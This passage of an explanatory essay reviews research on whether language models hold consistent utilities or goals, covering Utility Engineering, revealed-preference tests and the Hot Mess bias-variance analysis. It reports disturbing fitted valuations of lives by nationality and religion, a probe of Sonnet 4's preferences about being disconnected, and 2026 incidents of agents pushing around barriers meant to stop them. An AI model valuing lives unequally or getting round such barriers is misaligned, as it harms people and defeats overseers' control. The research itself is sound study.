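T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can change. If two words score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5, and is almost certain to be chosen when T is near zero. This randomness is little evidence of whether the model has goals, because the operator can remove it without retraining the model. Removing it would not show that the model has a goal either, since Shah's recipe gives a utility function for any fixed policy. Researchers have to look for goals in the pattern of the model's choices.

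### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a pattern in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. For each question, they showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and also swapped the order of the options. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program to pick the pairs likely to be most informative, such as those whose utilities seemed close.

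They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and a kayak 0.4, each with a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.6, divided by √0.36 = 0.6, is 1, so the language model should choose the horse about 84 per cent of the time. If the formula also predicts choices between pairs left out of the fitting, the answers reflect a common ranking.

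The fitted utilities predicted the language models' choices more accurately as the models got larger. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if a coin toss decided every answer. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. In questions with free-text answers, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

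This is good evidence that the answers of large models follow a fairly consistent ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is complete, because the models had no way to answer that two outcomes were incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign that the ranking was more complete. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, so it picked whichever option came first. It chose the car over 1,000 dollars, and 10,000 dollars over the car, in both orders.

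They interpret answering "A" in both orders as indifference, and found that averaging over the two orders made their utility models fit better. But a preferential gap could produce the same answers. If GPT-4o still picked "A" in both orders at 2,500 and 4,000 dollars, the small-improvement test would suggest incomplete preferences. The three amounts in the example are too far apart to show which explanation is right.

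One of their results also fits badly with the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which discounts the future at a constant rate. Given a choice between 1,000 dollars now and various sums later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as Ainslie's drinker does. Hyperbolic curves fitted the choices of more capable models better. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o would also reverse its preferences as the drinker does, because one reward was always immediate.

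### When the wording changes

Critics suspect that such experiments measure reactions to a questionnaire rather than lasting preferences. Language models can be very sensitive to how a question is formatted. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the format could shift a model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the ranking depended on the prompt by translating their questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, relabelling the options, and placing the questions after long extracts from software projects. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. However, the list included both an asteroid disaster and a free kayak, and two rankings that place such extremes in the same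 order will correlate well even if they differ on many close comparisons.

A commenter in the online discussion *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* accepts that language models have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but expects the strength of those preferences, and probably their direction, to change with the framing. Strength matters for the most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked GPT-4o for that figure. The researchers fitted a curve for N lives in each country:

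U(N) = a · ln N + b

If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp((difference in b) / a). With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in b gives a rate of about 10 to 1. If a new wording halved the difference, the rate would fall to about 3.2 to 1. A moderate change in utility therefore changes the exchange rate greatly.

Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and found that some of the pattern had persisted. In *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, an experimenter asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose among twelve tasks, varying the format of the answers and whether each option contained one task or two. The two models favoured and disfavoured the same tasks, but sometimes to substantially different degrees.

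A fitted utility function also depends on the role a model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as particular American politicians. The utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One network can therefore produce many rankings, and it might fit the description of an optimiser in each role. This is a kind of plurality, but the model is a pluralist agent only if several of the rankings influence the same decision at once.

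### Do stated preferences guide other behaviour?

Saying that the taxi driver wants to reach the airport was useful because it predicted what she would do if a bridge closed. *Do LLMs have desires* (2026) applies a similar standard to seven language models by testing whether they would work harder for outcomes they had chosen. As in the earlier work, their choices between pairs of outcomes were coherent, and some were disturbing. For example, the models rated the lives of atheists and Muslims much higher than those of Christians.

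The researchers needed tasks on which a model could do better if told to try harder. They chose four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Science, mathematics and coding tests were unsuitable because even a strongly worded prompt didn't raise the scores. The researchers told each model that its text was entered in a competition, and that a good result would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Three other models then judged which text was better.

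No model wrote reliably better on any task for an outcome it ranked highly. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction that the judges favoured:

| Change to the prompt | Features that moved in the favoured direction |
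|---|---|
| Telling the model to make its best effort | 88.1% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 66.1% |
| Offering an outcome the model ranked highly | 52.5% |
| Offering a harmful outcome | 40.7% |

Chance alone would give about 50 per cent. The first row counters the objection that the models were already writing as well as they could. Readers also suggested that the models might have recognised the scenario as fictional. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This reply is only partly convincing, because companies train models to avoid helping with harm, and that training may work even when a model treats the story as fiction. The study also did not test people, who might not write noticeably better essays for a distant good cause either.

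Still, the result weakens the case for calling these models optimisers. The utility function that fits their questionnaire choices didn't predict how hard they worked. The result doesn't support a pluralist model either, because nothing in the experiment suggests that another goal was competing with the outcome on offer.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, propose a test closer to real decisions. They ask a model how likely the possible facts are and what it would do, then look for the weights on each kind of mistake that best explain its decisions. If a model advising on treatment for an infection recommends it whenever the chance of infection exceeds 20 per cent, it is acting as if a missed infection were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it recommended treatment at 15 per cent and waiting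 at 40 per cent in otherwise similar cases, no fixed pair of weights would explain both decisions. The method can show that a model fails to pursue one goal consistently, even if each of its decisions sounds reasonable.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. When a language model goes wrong, it may consistently produce the same wrong result, or it may produce different results each time. They measured these as bias and variance, as in the explanation of take-the-best's success, except that here one trained model attempts the same task at least 30 times, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. The share of error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence:

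error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Take a program that a model writes repeatedly, and a software test that the program passes with probability p. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that a perfect model would always score 1. The average score is p, which gives

bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), error = 1 − p

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
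| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 10 to 90 per cent looks much less coherent although its variance is the same. The measure is more informative with several tests, because it distinguishes consistent failures from inconsistent ones. Suppose two models each fail one test in ten on average. A model that always fails the same test and passes the other nine has an error-incoherence of zero, while one that passes each of the ten tests 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent.

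Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

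Model size had mixed effects. On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

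### What the measure leaves out

The critic RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" even though it hardly ever failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. One of the researchers accepted in reply that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency between attempts. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, replied that a model with so little bias would be safer, and that trends in simple measurements predict future systems better than thought experiments do.

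RobertM also thinks the paper's abstract overstates the effect of size, because coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew in most of the experiments. With the Gemma3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. This criticism is fair, because the results show that larger models don't always become more consistent on hard questions, but not that they generally become less consistent.

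The finding about long reasoning is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers to a question seem plausible, whatever model is answering. Length itself may not be the cause, however, because error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning. Perhaps a model reasons for unusually long when it is already struggling, in which case the length is a symptom of inconsistency.

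It is also hard to draw conclusions about goals from tasks with known right answers. A model that always names the wrong capital city has a large bias, but it is probably just misinformed. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were well suited to their tasks, and they warn that bias could dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Their experiments are therefore evidence against predicting a model's mistakes on hard questions from a single wrong goal, but they don't show how a capable system would behave if training had given it such a goal.

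### Noise, mistakes and useful disagreement

Inconsistent answers can have simpler causes than the several goals or hypotheses a pluralist might see in them. One is random sampling, which an operator can remove by lowering the temperature. Another is mistakes, which can remain after random sampling is removed. The networks that imitated the downhill algorithm used no random sampling, yet their final positions varied with where they started.

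Averaging helps to separate inconsistency from bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged repeated answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If an answer has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. The repeated answers behaved like noisy readings from one instrument. To justify a pluralist model, its parts should contribute different information or pursue different needs, and together they should outperform the same number of repeated runs of a single model.

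Inconsistency about values needs a different test. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance. By Thornley's behavioural definition, Sonnet 4 lacked a preference. It may have been indifferent or had a preferential gap, or the question may have been ambiguous. An experimenter could test these explanations by slightly improving one option (the small-improvement test), then rewording the question, and seeing which change makes the answers consistent.

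In several incidents during 2026, AI agents persistently pursued a result over many steps and around the barriers meant to stop them, which counts against the evidence for incoherence. An agent can make random errors and still be persistent if it can notice a failed step and try another. But errors accumulate when nothing corrects them, as Hägele and colleagues point out, and many actions in the real world can't be undone.

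A good test of goal-directedness on long tasks would score the steps and the results separately. An experimenter could give an agent the same job a hundred times, block its usual method in half of the attempts, and record its steps and the result each time. If the steps varied widely but the result hardly changed, the agent would resemble a taxi driver who finds another way to the airport, even if each step looked random. If the result varied as much as the steps, a single goal would describe the agent poorly. To support the claim that it has several goals instead, the experimenter would need to predict which goal would prevail in each situation.
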